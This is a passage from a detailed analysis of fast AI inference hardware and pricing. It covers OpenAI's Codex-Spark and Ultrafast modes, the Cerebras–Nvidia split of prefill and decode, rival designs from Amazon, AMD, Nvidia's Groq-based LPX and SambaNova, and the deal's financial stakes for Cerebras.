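Codex-Spark was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It was the first product of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, which Cerebras values at more than $20 billion, according to *OpenAI“去英伟达化”首个试验品退役，模型行业进入快速淘汰期* (吕, 2026). The model accepted only text, up to 128,000 tokens, and didn't run tests unless the user asked. OpenAI gave it a separate usage limit and warned of queues at busy times. Within ten days OpenAI had made it about 30 percent faster, according to a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026).

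The model lasted seven months. In September, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI would retire it the following week because use kept falling and the company had clearly better models, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *OpenAI关停史上最快模型* (2026). One developer called it fun but unusable. Another complained that reading a project and its logs quickly filled the context window. Some users mainly missed its separate usage limit, which they had relied on when their main allowance ran out.

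Codex-Spark's accuracy was a serious weakness. *速度不敵智慧？* (林, 2026) reports that it scored 58.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at the command line, while the full GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 percent. If a user repeats a failed task until it succeeds, and each attempt has those odds, the small model needs 1.71 attempts on average and the large one 1.29. At 65 seconds per attempt for the small model and 160 for the large one, the small model still finishes sooner, after an average of 111 seconds instead of 207. But if a person has to spend more than about four minutes checking each attempt, the small model is slower overall. Real failures tend to repeat on the same hard tasks, which makes the comparison worse for the small model.

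#### Ultrafast mode

Ultrafast was meant to give users faster output without a weaker model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most intelligent model, running on Cerebras at up to 750 tokens per second. Cerebras (2026) states that the model had the same weights and numerical precision as on OpenAI's standard service. Few could try it, however. OpenAI told applicants on its sign-up page, *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, that capacity was limited and that it would choose customers by workload and availability.

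The next Ultrafast model, GPT-6 Astra, ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the Standard speed, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026). OpenAI's engineers achieved this partly by using the company's own models to improve the inference software. In the October update, GPT-6.1 Sol reached up to 300 tokens per second in Codex, and its API speed rose up to sixfold, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 models also have an Ultrafast mode, but OpenAI's price list doesn't identify the chips it runs on.

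Two months before the joint announcement, Nvidia was already promoting its GPUs to the kind of customer that Cerebras wants. The GPUs' peak of 300 tokens per second is well short of the wafers' 750, but for the first task in the table the difference is only 20 seconds. The wafers have a clearer advantage when the agent writes a lot between tool calls.

### How much faster whole tasks became

Cerebras tested whole tasks as well as output speed. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on a sample from GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models, and found that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster than the standard service. 林 gives the times as 83 seconds for Ultrafast and 7.7 minutes for the standard service.

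These results fit the time budget well. If output really was 14 times faster and nothing else changed, decode took about 88 percent of the original 7.7 minutes and everything else took 54 seconds, which is nearly two-thirds of the faster run. OpenAI gives 14-fold as a maximum. If the actual increase was smaller, decode must have taken an even larger share of the original time. GDP-Val tasks therefore seem to involve a lot of writing and little waiting for tools. An agent that spends most of its time on a slow test suite would gain far less.

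Cerebras also reports a 6.9-fold gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, but doesn't clearly name the baseline. Cerebras' earlier post *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) compared Ultrafast with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. This ratio can't be credited to the hardware alone, because the models ran in different agent programs and may write very different amounts before answering.

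Artificial Analysis independently measured Cerebras' speed on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Digital Today reports the result as 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based cloud and 23 times that of the median service. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, Cerebras took 5.6 seconds and the model's official service took 163.7 seconds. At 981 tokens per second, 500 tokens take about half a second, so the other 5 seconds went to something else, such as prefill, queuing or reasoning that doesn't count toward the 500. The 29-fold difference is due as much to the official service being slow as to Cerebras' wafers being fast.

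There is much less evidence on how speed affects the people who use agents. Jeffrey Wang, a researcher at OpenAI, told Cerebras that tasks which used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to turn to something else. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, an early customer, said the speed lets developers work with more focus. Both comments are plausible, but the sellers chose whom to quote. A better test would randomly assign developers to fast and slow versions of the same model and compare how much work each group finished.

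### What customers pay for speed

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, shows how steeply the price rises with speed. These are the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra per million tokens:

| Processing | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Background, finished within 8 hours | $4.80 | $24 |
| Standard | $8 | $40 |
| Fast | $16 | $80 |
| Ultrafast until 28 February 2027 | $24 | $120 |
| Ultrafast from 1 March 2027 | $48 | $240 |

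OpenAI never published a price for the August preview on Cerebras, as Collab365's *A 14x faster model tier is coming* noted at the time. Individuals need a $500-a-month subscription to use GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, according to *ChatGPT Pro 3단계 개편 정리* (2026), and Ultrafast uses up their allowance faster than the normal mode.

In Ultrafast mode, GPT-6.1 Sol costs six times the Standard rate for input as well as output. The input rate matters for agents because they use many more input tokens than output tokens. Suppose each of the 20 steps has a 100,000-token prompt, with 96 percent of it cached, the hit rate Vercel lists for GPT-6 Astra. Excluding cache storage charges, the task costs $0.45 at Standard rates and $2.71 at Ultrafast rates. Output accounts for 22 percent of either bill, so most of the premium is for input.

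Raising the output speed from 50 to 300 tokens per second finishes the task 167 seconds sooner for an extra $2.26, or about $49 per hour of waiting saved. For the long-reasoning task with the same prompts, it costs about $13 per hour saved. Either price would be reasonable for a company whose engineer is waiting at the screen, but the company would gain almost nothing if the task ran overnight.

### Is there a large market for fast tokens?

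The argument that customers will pay more for faster output depends on work in which delays are expensive. OpenAI suggests using Ultrafast to find the cause of an outage while it is still happening, examine suspicious transactions, and answer shoppers before they abandon a purchase. On a customer call, an agent may have to check several systems before replying, and a long pause spoils the conversation. OpenAI's researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, they can increasingly run several rounds in one working day.

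In these cases, the buyer compares the price of tokens with the cost of the outage or the lost sale, so even paying six times as much per token can be a minor expense.

But most agent work may not be like this. An agent that updates old code or sorts documents overnight can take an extra hour without causing problems, and its owner cares mostly about the bill. OpenAI charges 30 percent less than its Standard price for background work that can take up to two hours, and 40 percent less for work that can take up to eight. Its *Fast mode FAQ* advises against using Fast mode for large data-processing jobs because they often don't need the speed. OpenAI also wrote in February that GPUs produce the cheapest tokens for broad use.

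Cheap tokens have also become much cheaper. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI charged half as much or less for these models as for their predecessors. A million output tokens cost $0.50 from Luna, the smaller model, and 240 times as much from GPT-6.2 Astra in Ultrafast mode. Luna can't do the same work as Astra, but a company with many routine tasks could reasonably spend its budget on Luna.

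Codex-Spark's failure is weaker evidence against the premium market than it appears. 吕 concludes that its speed didn't keep users, but those users were also leaving a less accurate model for better ones, including a full-size model on the same kind of Cerebras hardware. The GPT-6.2 price increase in March should be more informative. If customers keep using Ultrafast after its price rises from three to six times the Standard rate, they probably have work that needs the speed.

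### Running many slower agents instead

A customer in a hurry can also divide the work. Suppose a team has eight unrelated bugs, each of which takes a slow agent 160 seconds and a fast one 65. One fast agent fixing them in turn takes 520 seconds. Eight slow agents working in parallel take 160 seconds and use the same number of tokens at the cheaper rate. Working in parallel also suits GPUs, which work best with large batches.

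Running several slow agents in parallel works less well for a single task, because many steps depend on the one before. For example, an agent can't read a test result before the test has run. The task takes one slow agent 160 seconds and the fast agent 65. For four slow agents to match the fast one, they would have to split at least 79 percent of the work among them, before counting the time to divide it and combine the results. Even with an unlimited number of slow agents, the share would have to be at least 59 percent. Each agent also has to read much of the same background.

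People's attention also limits how many agents they can use at once. Someone who runs eight agents has to keep track of eight problems and review eight results. Cerebras makes this argument for Ultrafast, saying users no longer need to switch between parallel sessions to get the most out of their agents. It still recommends Standard processing for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

Many customers will probably combine faster and slower output. In February, OpenAI described a future version of Codex that responds quickly to its user while subagents do longer jobs in the background. Developers can already choose the speed for each API request, so they could pay the premium only for the steps that delay everything else.

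## Other chips that can share the work

An operator who wants different chips for prefill and decode has options besides the Cerebras and Nvidia design. Cerebras made similar agreements with Amazon in March 2026 and with AMD in July. Nvidia sells its own fast decode machine, based on technology from the chip company Groq. The chip company SambaNova combines its processors with ordinary GPUs. The simplest alternative is to use GPUs for both stages.

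The sellers claim gains from twofold to 35-fold. They use different measures and baselines, so the system with the largest claimed gain isn't necessarily the best.

### Amazon's chips with Cerebras wafers

In its arrangement with Cerebras, Amazon uses its own AI chip, Trainium, to process the prompt and a CS-3 to generate the output. The KV cache travels over the Elastic Fabric Adapter, Amazon's network connection for demanding workloads, which can deliver data out of order.

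Cerebras projected five times more "high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint". It didn't define the footprint or name the baseline, which was most likely the same amount of equipment, all of it CS-3s. The gain per megawatt can also differ a lot from the gain per footprint. If the combination served five times as many tokens from the same floor space but drew twice the power, it would serve only 2.5 times as many tokens per megawatt.

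Customers can only rent this system through Bedrock, Amazon's online service for AI models, so a company building its own data center can't choose it. In March, Amazon promised a launch within a couple of months. The plan included both CS-3s that run both stages and the split version. The split version may have taken longer. In November, Amazon was still one of the companies with early access to Cerebras' software for disaggregated inference.

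Amazon may also come to depend less on Cerebras's wafers. On 1 December, the same day as the Nvidia announcement, it unveiled Trainium3SR, a chip meant to speed up inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as Amazon's entry into low-latency chips. If Trainium3SR is fast enough at decode, Amazon could run both stages of inference on its own hardware.

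### AMD's GPUs with Cerebras wafers

AMD's version uses Helios, its rack of Instinct GPUs, for prompts and the wafers for output. In the July press release, AMD (2026) gives an expected gain of up to five times more tokens per second per watt. A footnote explains the comparison:

- AMD and Cerebras calculated the gain with a model and did not measure it.
- The baseline is a system that contains only Cerebras wafers.
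- Both systems generate output at a comparable speed for each user.
- The language model is Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters.

The claim is stronger because it keeps the speed per user comparable. But like Cerebras' November measurement, it has no GPU-only baseline, and the footnote doesn't give the lengths of the prompts and answers.

Cerebras has cited a fivefold gain three times: per footprint with Amazon, per watt with AMD, and per megawatt in its November production result with AMD GPUs. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the upper limit on the gain depends on the traffic. If the companies assumed similar traffic, they would get similar results for any efficient prefill chip. The November result also came from GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model than Kimi K2.6, so it doesn't confirm the July projection.

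It shows that the AMD pairing works with real customers' requests. Cerebras planned to install Helios racks in its own data centers and offer the pairing first through Cerebras Cloud.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia can also split inference without Cerebras, using language processing units (LPUs) designed by Groq. These chips keep a model in SRAM, as Cerebras's wafers do. In December 2025, Nvidia and Groq made a deal that the press valued at about $20 billion and often called a purchase.

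Nvidia's deal with Groq was legally a license combined with hiring. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a non-exclusive license for the LPU technology and states that Nvidia hired "certain Groq employees". Nvidia did not buy Groq's shares, existing products or customer contracts.

The accounts look more like those of an acquisition. Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and agreed to pay about $4 billion more within a year. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price above the value of the assets a buyer can identify. Nvidia attributes the goodwill, about 85 percent of the price, mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology. It still owed $3.96 billion at the end of April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026).

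These payments come to about $17 billion. The other $3 billion may be pay for the employees who moved, which companies often account for separately, but Nvidia doesn't explain the difference in its note on the deal.

Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, argue in a letter to Nvidia that it acquired Groq "in all but name". Groq's chief executive and president both moved to Nvidia. The senators argue that other companies gain little from being able to license the technology when the people who would improve it now work for Nvidia. This is a strong argument about Groq's future as a chip designer, but Groq still exists and runs its own cloud service. In August, Groq announced that it would install the machines Nvidia had developed from Groq's technology.

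### How the LPX rack works

Nvidia calls the machine Groq 3 LPX. Each rack has 256 LPUs with about 0.5 GB of SRAM each and no HBM. Nvidia says the rack has a total of 128 GB of SRAM with 40 PB/s of bandwidth, plus 12 TB of slower DDR5 memory. Cerebras' CS-4 has about as much SRAM (132 GB) but more than three times the bandwidth.

Each LPU holds so little data that even a small model needs tensor parallelism over many chips, so the delay in each exchange between chips matters a great deal. In many systems, one chip requests the data, another confirms that it is ready, and the transfer may still wait for other traffic.

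LPX avoids most of this waiting by scheduling data transfers before the model runs. Nvidia explains that the compiler (the software that prepares the model for the chips) sets when each piece of data will move and over which link. An LPU sends its results in 320-byte pieces as soon as each is ready, without first finishing a whole matrix. The hardware continually corrects for slight drift between the chips' clocks so that the chips can follow one schedule.

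Each LPU also has about 2.5 TB/s of bandwidth to other LPUs, roughly 17 times the external bandwidth of a whole CS-3, so LPX can split each layer across many chips, which Cerebras can't do across wafers.

Nvidia pairs LPX with the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, and describes three ways to divide the work:

- **Prefill and decode:** The GPUs process the prompt and send the cache once per turn. LPX then generates the whole answer, as the wafers do in the Cerebras design.
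- **Attention and feed-forward layers:** The GPUs keep the cache and run attention, while LPX runs the feed-forward networks (FFNs).
- **Drafting:** For speculative decoding, LPX runs the small draft model and the GPUs run the large one. Each machine keeps its own model's cache, so only draft tokens cross between them.

The first option needs a lot of SRAM. Kimi K3's 1.5 TB of weights alone would fill 12 LPX racks, leaving no room for caches. Drafting needs far less SRAM, but the GPUs still have to run the whole large model, and the speed depends on how many of the proposed tokens the large model accepts.

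#### Attention on GPUs, feed-forward layers on LPX

The second option is attention–FFN disaggregation, which Cerebras and Nvidia are also studying for their joint system. For one request, it works like this:

1. The GPUs process the prompt and keep its cache in their own memory.
2. To generate a token, the GPUs run the attention part of the first layer, which reads the cache.
3. They send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to LPX.
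4. The LPUs run that layer's feed-forward network and send their result back.
5. The two machines repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining layers. The model then picks the token, and the GPUs begin the next one.

Nvidia specifies one exchange for each full-attention layer. LPX can presumably run the linear-attention layers of a model like Kimi K3 without the GPUs, which would avoid many exchanges.

The division leaves the growing caches in HBM and puts the feed-forward weights in SRAM. These weights are fixed in size and shared by all requests, so an operator can work out in advance how much SRAM the weights need. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a set of engineering notes on the design, adds that batching barely improves GPU utilization in the attention part of decode, because the GPU must still read a separate cache for each request.

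### One cache transfer or an exchange for every layer

Kimi K3 shows how different the demands on the network are. For a 100,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, if the GPUs hand over the cache, they send 1.8 GB once, which takes 36 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s. The decode machine can then finish the answer without them.

With the attention–FFN split, the cache stays where it is. Each exchange sends about 14 KB from the GPUs to LPX and another 14 KB back. With 24 full-attention layers, this comes to 0.69 MB per token, or 344 MB for the answer. The split therefore moves less data than a cache transfer unless the answer is longer than about 2,600 tokens. (K3 uses some results from earlier layers, which could increase these transfers.)

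However, the 344 MB crosses the network in 24,000 separate transfers, and the next calculation has to wait for each of them. The table shows the highest possible output speed for one user if the calculations themselves took no time:

| Exchanges per token | 2 microseconds each way | 5 microseconds each way | 10 microseconds each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, in full-attention layers only | 10,400 tokens/s | 4,200 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
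| 93, in every layer | 2,700 tokens/s | 1,100 tokens/s | 540 tokens/s |

A cache transfer needs high bandwidth, while the attention–FFN split needs short and predictable delays. If one transfer in a thousand arrived a millisecond late, the 500-token answer would take about 24 milliseconds longer with 24 exchanges per token and 93 milliseconds longer with 93. The same delay during a single cache transfer would add about a millisecond in total.

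Nvidia says on its product page that the connection between the GPU and LPX racks reduces latency "to near zero", which is too vague to use in this calculation. The precise scheduling applies to links between LPUs. Transfers to and from the GPUs are probably less predictable, because GPUs don't run on the LPU compiler's schedule.

#### What each method needs from memory

After a cache transfer, the decode machine has to store both the weights and the caches, so a group of 59 wafers can hold only 189 K3 requests of 256,000 tokens. With the attention–FFN split, the GPUs store the caches instead. According to Nvidia, a Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, which is enough for the caches of more than 5,000 such requests.

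The GPUs still have to read every active cache for each new token, so they can't serve all those requests quickly. The rack's bandwidth is 1.6 PB/s, and each request has about 3.5 GB of cache. At 400 tokens per second, the system has 2.5 milliseconds for each token. If reading the caches can take half that time, the rack can serve about 560 requests at once. At 2,000 tokens per second, it can serve only about 110.

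The split therefore looks most useful for long prompts at a few hundred tokens per second. At higher speeds, the GPUs' memory bandwidth becomes the limit again, and an operator would need more GPU racks to serve the same number of users.

The same method could help Cerebras. Without caches on the wafers, each wafer could hold two of K3's layers, and the model would need 47 wafers instead of 59. The number of requests would no longer depend on the wafers' spare SRAM. But at 5 microseconds each way, 24 exchanges would add 240 microseconds to every token, which is a lot for a system meant to generate one every 500 to 1,000 microseconds.

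### The evidence for LPX

Artificial Analysis measured LPX at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, using prompts of 100,000 tokens, and at 3,382 using prompts of 10,000 tokens. The longer prompts didn't slow the output, which matters for agents because their prompts grow with every step.

Nvidia advertises this as four times the speed of the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's result came from a private, pre-release system, while the competing results came from public services with live traffic. Other customers' requests can slow a public service, so the comparison favors Nvidia.

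The test also doesn't show whether the attention–FFN split works well. At one byte per weight, Gemma's weights take 31 GB and fit easily in one LPX rack, so the system didn't need to divide the layers between racks. Nvidia has published only projections for very large models.

Nvidia's largest projection, on its product page, is that Vera Rubin GPUs with LPX will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 NVL72, the rack that came before the GB300. This applies to models with trillions of parameters at 400 tokens per second per user, with a context of 400,000 tokens. Part of the gain must come from replacing the old GPUs with Vera Rubin, so the figure doesn't show how much LPX adds. The GB200 was probably also near its speed limit at 400 tokens per second, which would inflate the ratio.

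The hardware is available, at least to early buyers. Nvidia announced full production in August and named Nebius as the first AI cloud to adopt LPX. Groq had not yet brought its own LPX machines online.

### SambaNova's decode chips

SambaNova also uses GPUs for prefill and runs decode on its own chips, called reconfigurable dataflow units (RDUs). The compiler arranges each RDU to match the model's sequence of operations, so data can pass directly from one operation to the next. This design is meant to avoid some of the repeated trips to memory that slow a GPU down.

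In June, SambaNova demonstrated Nvidia B200 GPUs working with its SN40 chips. The company's *The First Disaggregated Inference Demo for AI Agents Is Live* (2026) reports twice the speed of B200s alone, which Artificial Analysis verified. The system was running at one Vector Core Compute data center, and its first commercial customer was Together.ai, which sells access to AI models.

Twofold is the smallest gain that any of these companies advertises, but it has a better baseline than most. It is measured against GPUs of the same kind, which is the comparison an operator with a GPU cluster needs. It does not measure throughput per megawatt. A twofold speedup can also save an agent a lot of time. In the earlier 20-step task, going from 100 to 200 tokens per second saves 50 seconds, more than half of what going to 2,000 would save.

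SambaNova's newer SN50 chip can work with older GPUs. AI Infra Summit (2026) describes a July test that used four Nvidia H200s for prefill and a rack of 16 SN50s for decode. SambaNova presents this as a way for operators to keep using GPUs they already own. In June, SambaNova had not yet released the SN50 and was targeting a tenfold gain in throughput at 500 tokens per second per user.

Intel and SambaNova have a related design that adds a third kind of processor (Intel, 2026). Intel's Xeon 6 chips run the agent's tools, such as compilers and tests. This could help with tasks where the tools take longer to run than the model.

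The link between the GPUs and RDUs is less well documented. MAN\SH AI's *SambaNova Disaggregated Inference*, a personal essay, names Nvidia's NIXL library and the inference engines vLLM and SGLang. An operator should confirm these details with SambaNova before relying on them.

### GPUs for both stages

An operator can also divide a cluster of identical GPUs into a prefill pool and a decode pool. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, leading AI labs already use this setup in production, along with wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over many GPUs. The benchmark covers recent GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, so buyers have far more independent data on this option than on any mixed system.

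Using GPUs for both pools is also the most flexible option, because the operator can move GPUs from one pool to the other when answers get longer and prompts get shorter. Both pools store the cache in compatible formats and run the same software, and engineers have to learn only one kind of machine.

The gains are smaller, though. In simulations by Forys and colleagues, separate pools raised throughput for agents by a factor of up to 1.82. Output for each user is also still far slower than on the wafers.

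Nvidia had planned a separate chip for processing prompts, the Rubin CPX, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel and SambaNova team up on heterogenous AI inference platform* reports that it won't come to market. For now, an operator who buys from Nvidia has to use its general-purpose GPUs for prefill and pay for HBM bandwidth that this stage hardly uses.

### Which option suits which operator

The table compares the systems as of early December 2026.

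| System | Division of work | Link | Claimed gain | Baseline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Cerebras | Trainium for prefill, CS-3 for decode | Elastic Fabric Adapter | 5 times the fast-token capacity per footprint, projected | Probably CS-3s alone | Announced for Bedrock; split version probably still in preparation |
| AMD and Cerebras | AMD GPUs for prefill, wafers for decode | KVPortal | Up to 5 times the tokens per second per watt, modeled | Wafers alone | In production since November |
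| Nvidia and Cerebras | GB300 for prefill, CS-3 for decode | KVPortal over Ethernet | Greater throughput per megawatt, no figure | Not stated | First deployments begun |
| Vera Rubin and LPX | GPUs for prefill and attention, LPX for feed-forward layers | Direct connection between racks | Up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt, projected | GB200 NVL72 | LPX in full production since August |
| SambaNova | GPUs for prefill, RDUs for decode | Reportedly NIXL | 2 times the speed, measured | B200 GPUs alone | Live at one data center in June |
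| GPUs only | Separate pools of GPUs | NIXL or similar | Up to 1.82 times the throughput, simulated | GPUs running both stages together | Common in production |

GPUs alone should be the default for most operators. They suit traffic that changes from day to day and customers who care more about price than speed. An operator can start with them and add decode hardware later if enough customers will pay for faster output.

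The Cerebras combinations make the most sense for large, steady workloads that need 1,000 tokens per second or more per user. For these workloads, the choice of prefill chip matters less than the choice of wafers. AMD has the only published production result, which gives an operator starting from scratch a reason to prefer it. An operator that already has GB300 racks and runs Dynamo would probably find the Nvidia version easier to add. Amazon's version suits a company that already uses Bedrock and wants to rent the service.

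LPX is a natural candidate for operators who already plan to buy Vera Rubin racks, especially if they serve many users with very long prompts at a few hundred tokens per second. Buying both machines from Nvidia also makes one supplier responsible for any problems between them. Before placing a large order, operators should ask for a test that compares the attention–FFN split with Vera Rubin GPUs alone on a model with at least a trillion parameters.

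SambaNova is worth considering for an operator that has older GPUs and customers who would be satisfied with a moderate increase in speed. MAN\SH AI also describes SambaNova's racks as air-cooled, so they could be used in a building without the liquid cooling that a GB300 rack requires.

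## What each company gains and risks

The deal matters far more to Cerebras than to Nvidia. On 30 November 2026, the day before the announcement, Cerebras shares closed at about $100, roughly 46 percent below their IPO price in May. The company was growing quickly, but it was still losing money and relied on one customer for much of its future revenue.

### Cerebras before the deal

Cerebras priced its initial public offering at $185 a share. The shares closed their first day of trading at $311.07, according to Financial News' *Cerebras, the 'NVIDIA Rival,' Surges 68% on Nasdaq Debut* (2026). By 11 November they were about 74 percent below the record set on that first day, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026). BNN Bloomberg puts the company's market value on 30 November at $24.19 billion. That is still three times the $8.1 billion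 valuation private investors gave it in September 2025.

Cerebras' "core" revenue, the company's own adjusted figure, rose 70 percent from a year earlier to $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). Under standard accounting rules, revenue was $210.8 million and the company lost 67 cents a share, according to *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

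Most of the gap comes from warrants, rights to buy shares at a set price. Cerebras gives warrants to its major customers, and accountants treat them as a discount. This discount reduced revenue in the quarter by $36.4 million, or about 15 percent. The core figure adds this back and leaves out about $16 million of pass-through revenue, money that a company collects to cover other parties' charges. The core figure is useful for following demand, but the warrants are still a cost to shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company if customers use them.

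In November, Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue to between $940 million and $960 million. About a third of that has to come in the fourth quarter, for which the company expects $310 million to $330 million, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). The midpoint of that range is 39 percent above the third-quarter figure.

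#### A few large customers

Cerebras first filed to go public in 2024, but its dependence on G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, complicated the offering. G42 was its chief customer and also held substantial warrants. Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026) reports that investors questioned this relationship and that a US government committee on foreign investment reviewed G42's stock deal. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025. A new filing in April 2026 named four anchor customers: G42, Amazon, OpenAI and a university in Abu Dhabi.

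The dependence has since shifted to OpenAI. According to International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026), Cerebras has $26.1 billion in future revenue commitments, which is about 27 times its expected revenue for 2026. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, said that a significant portion comes from OpenAI. Since Cerebras values the OpenAI contract at more than $20 billion, OpenAI's share could be over three-quarters, depending on how much of the contract is included in those commitments. OpenAI has also run a later Ultrafast model on Nvidia GPUs, so it has another supplier for fast output, although Nvidia's is slower.

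The Microsoft agreement, which Cerebras announced on 12 November, should help widen its customer base. Microsoft is the third major cloud provider to choose Cerebras hardware, after Amazon and Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026). Feldman expects the first revenue in early 2027 and has promised details next year.

Wheatley notes that Cerebras's backlog grew only from $25 billion to $26 billion during the quarter, which does little to ease concerns that the newer deals are small. But this is weak evidence about the Microsoft deal, which the backlog figure probably doesn't include. Cerebras signed that deal about a month before announcing it, so probably after the quarter had ended.

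### How investors and analysts reacted

Cerebras shares closed 17.29 percent higher on 1 December, according to Yicai's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026). Many press accounts give larger figures because reporters checked the price earlier in the day. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) collects several, including 19 percent from CNBC and 25 percent from Barron's.

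| Time on 1 December | Rise in Cerebras shares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading opened | 18 to 21% | The News International |
| 10:40 a.m. in New York | 26.67% | GuruFocus, cited by Inquisitr |
| Early afternoon | About 26% | BNN Bloomberg |
| Close | 17.29% | Yicai |

GuruFocus, a stock research site, gave the 10:40 price as $126.11. That implies a close of about $117, still 37 percent below the offer price. The day's gain added about $4.2 billion to the company's value, down from more than $6 billion earlier in the session.

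A one-day jump in the share price is weak evidence of what the deal is worth. After the November results and the Microsoft announcement, the shares rose almost 18 percent in late trading, but by the end of the month they had returned to about their 11 November level.

Tom O'Malley of Barclays wrote that the deal further disproves the view that Cerebras' product is "a flash in the pan" or has a technological flaw, and that it gives the company access to more potential customers. Nvidia's willingness to build a joint system is some evidence against a serious flaw, but Cerebras' production result with AMD GPUs is more direct evidence.

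The point about customers matters more because Cerebras' hardware revenue fell 29 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter, to $68.9 million, while its cloud revenue rose 265 percent. The reference design is for hardware buyers, operators who want machines in their own data centers. If O'Malley is right, hardware sales should recover in 2027.

GuruFocus was more cautious, saying that the deal validates the technology but "is not yet revenue", and that the company's market value was about 32 times the midpoint of its 2026 forecast (about 30 times at the close). That caution fits what the companies disclosed, since a reference design doesn't oblige anyone to buy. The first deployments may already be bringing in some money, but outsiders can't tell how much.

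Nvidia still competes with Cerebras for decode, both with its GPUs and with LPX, the rack it developed from Groq's technology. Barron's was therefore only partly right that the deal had turned Cerebras' biggest threat into an ally.

Cerebras shares were already expensive, at 53 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with just under 10 times for Nvidia, according to BNN Bloomberg. Investors are therefore counting on many years of growth, and a partnership that brought in only modest sales would disappoint them. The 13 analysts who cover the stock were more optimistic than the market, with a median price target of $207.

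### More customers, but fewer wafers for each

In the announcement, Sean Lie said that splitting the work lets Cerebras "deliver faster inference at scale". Scale is a problem for the company, which International Business Times describes as under mounting pressure to expand computing capacity and overcome a shortage of data centers. StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026) reports that the company had 600 megawatts of data center capacity under contract in August. That could power about 22,000 CS-3s at up to 27 kW each, not counting the power needed for cooling.

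Cerebras would keep much of the benefit from any gain in throughput per megawatt, because about two-thirds of its revenue now comes from cloud and other services. If GPUs take over prefill, Cerebras can generate and sell more output from the wafers it already has, without waiting for another building. It would also need to raise less money. Wheatley reports that Cerebras is reviewing its financing options, and because its share price has fallen so much, it would have to give up more ownership for every dollar it raises by selling stock.

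But the same efficiency means that each customer needs fewer wafers. In the earlier example of a service with 100 requests per second, 50 CS-3s could do all the work, or ten CS-3s and one GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis' estimate that 24 CS-3s cost as much as five racks makes one rack worth about 4.8 CS-3s. The comparison is then:

| | CS-3s alone | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Cerebras machines | 50 | 10 |
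| Spending on Nvidia machines | 0 | 4.8 |
| Total, in CS-3 prices | 50 | 14.8 |

The customer spends 70 percent less. Cerebras sells 80 percent fewer machines for the same traffic, and about a third of what the customer still spends goes to Nvidia. Cerebras would need five times as much traffic to sell as many wafers as before. (The example suits the split well. For traffic with less prefill, both the saving and the lost sales are smaller.)

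The collaboration shouldn't hurt Cerebras while it has more orders than it can fill, and it could bring in customers who would never have paid for 50 CS-3s. It could become a danger later if Cerebras builds enough capacity to catch up with demand and the market for very fast output is smaller than it hoped.

The joint system also weakens one of Cerebras' selling points. Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs and their rising cost create an opening for Cerebras hardware. A customer who orders the joint system still needs GPUs, though far fewer than for a cluster that also uses them for decode. An operator that already owns GB300 racks avoids the wait and is probably the easiest customer for Cerebras to win.

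### Why Nvidia would help a competitor

Nvidia's stated reason for the collaboration is demand from agents. In its release, Ian Buck said that the combination "expands the opportunity for agentic services". That demand is a reason to sell such a system, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia would choose Cerebras for decode when it has its own decode machine, the result of a Groq deal that the press valued at about $20 billion.

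In *엔비디아, 'AI칩 경쟁사' 세레브라스와도 동맹*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) interprets the deal as Nvidia's strategy of working even with competitors to strengthen its lead as inference grows. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but several facts fit it.

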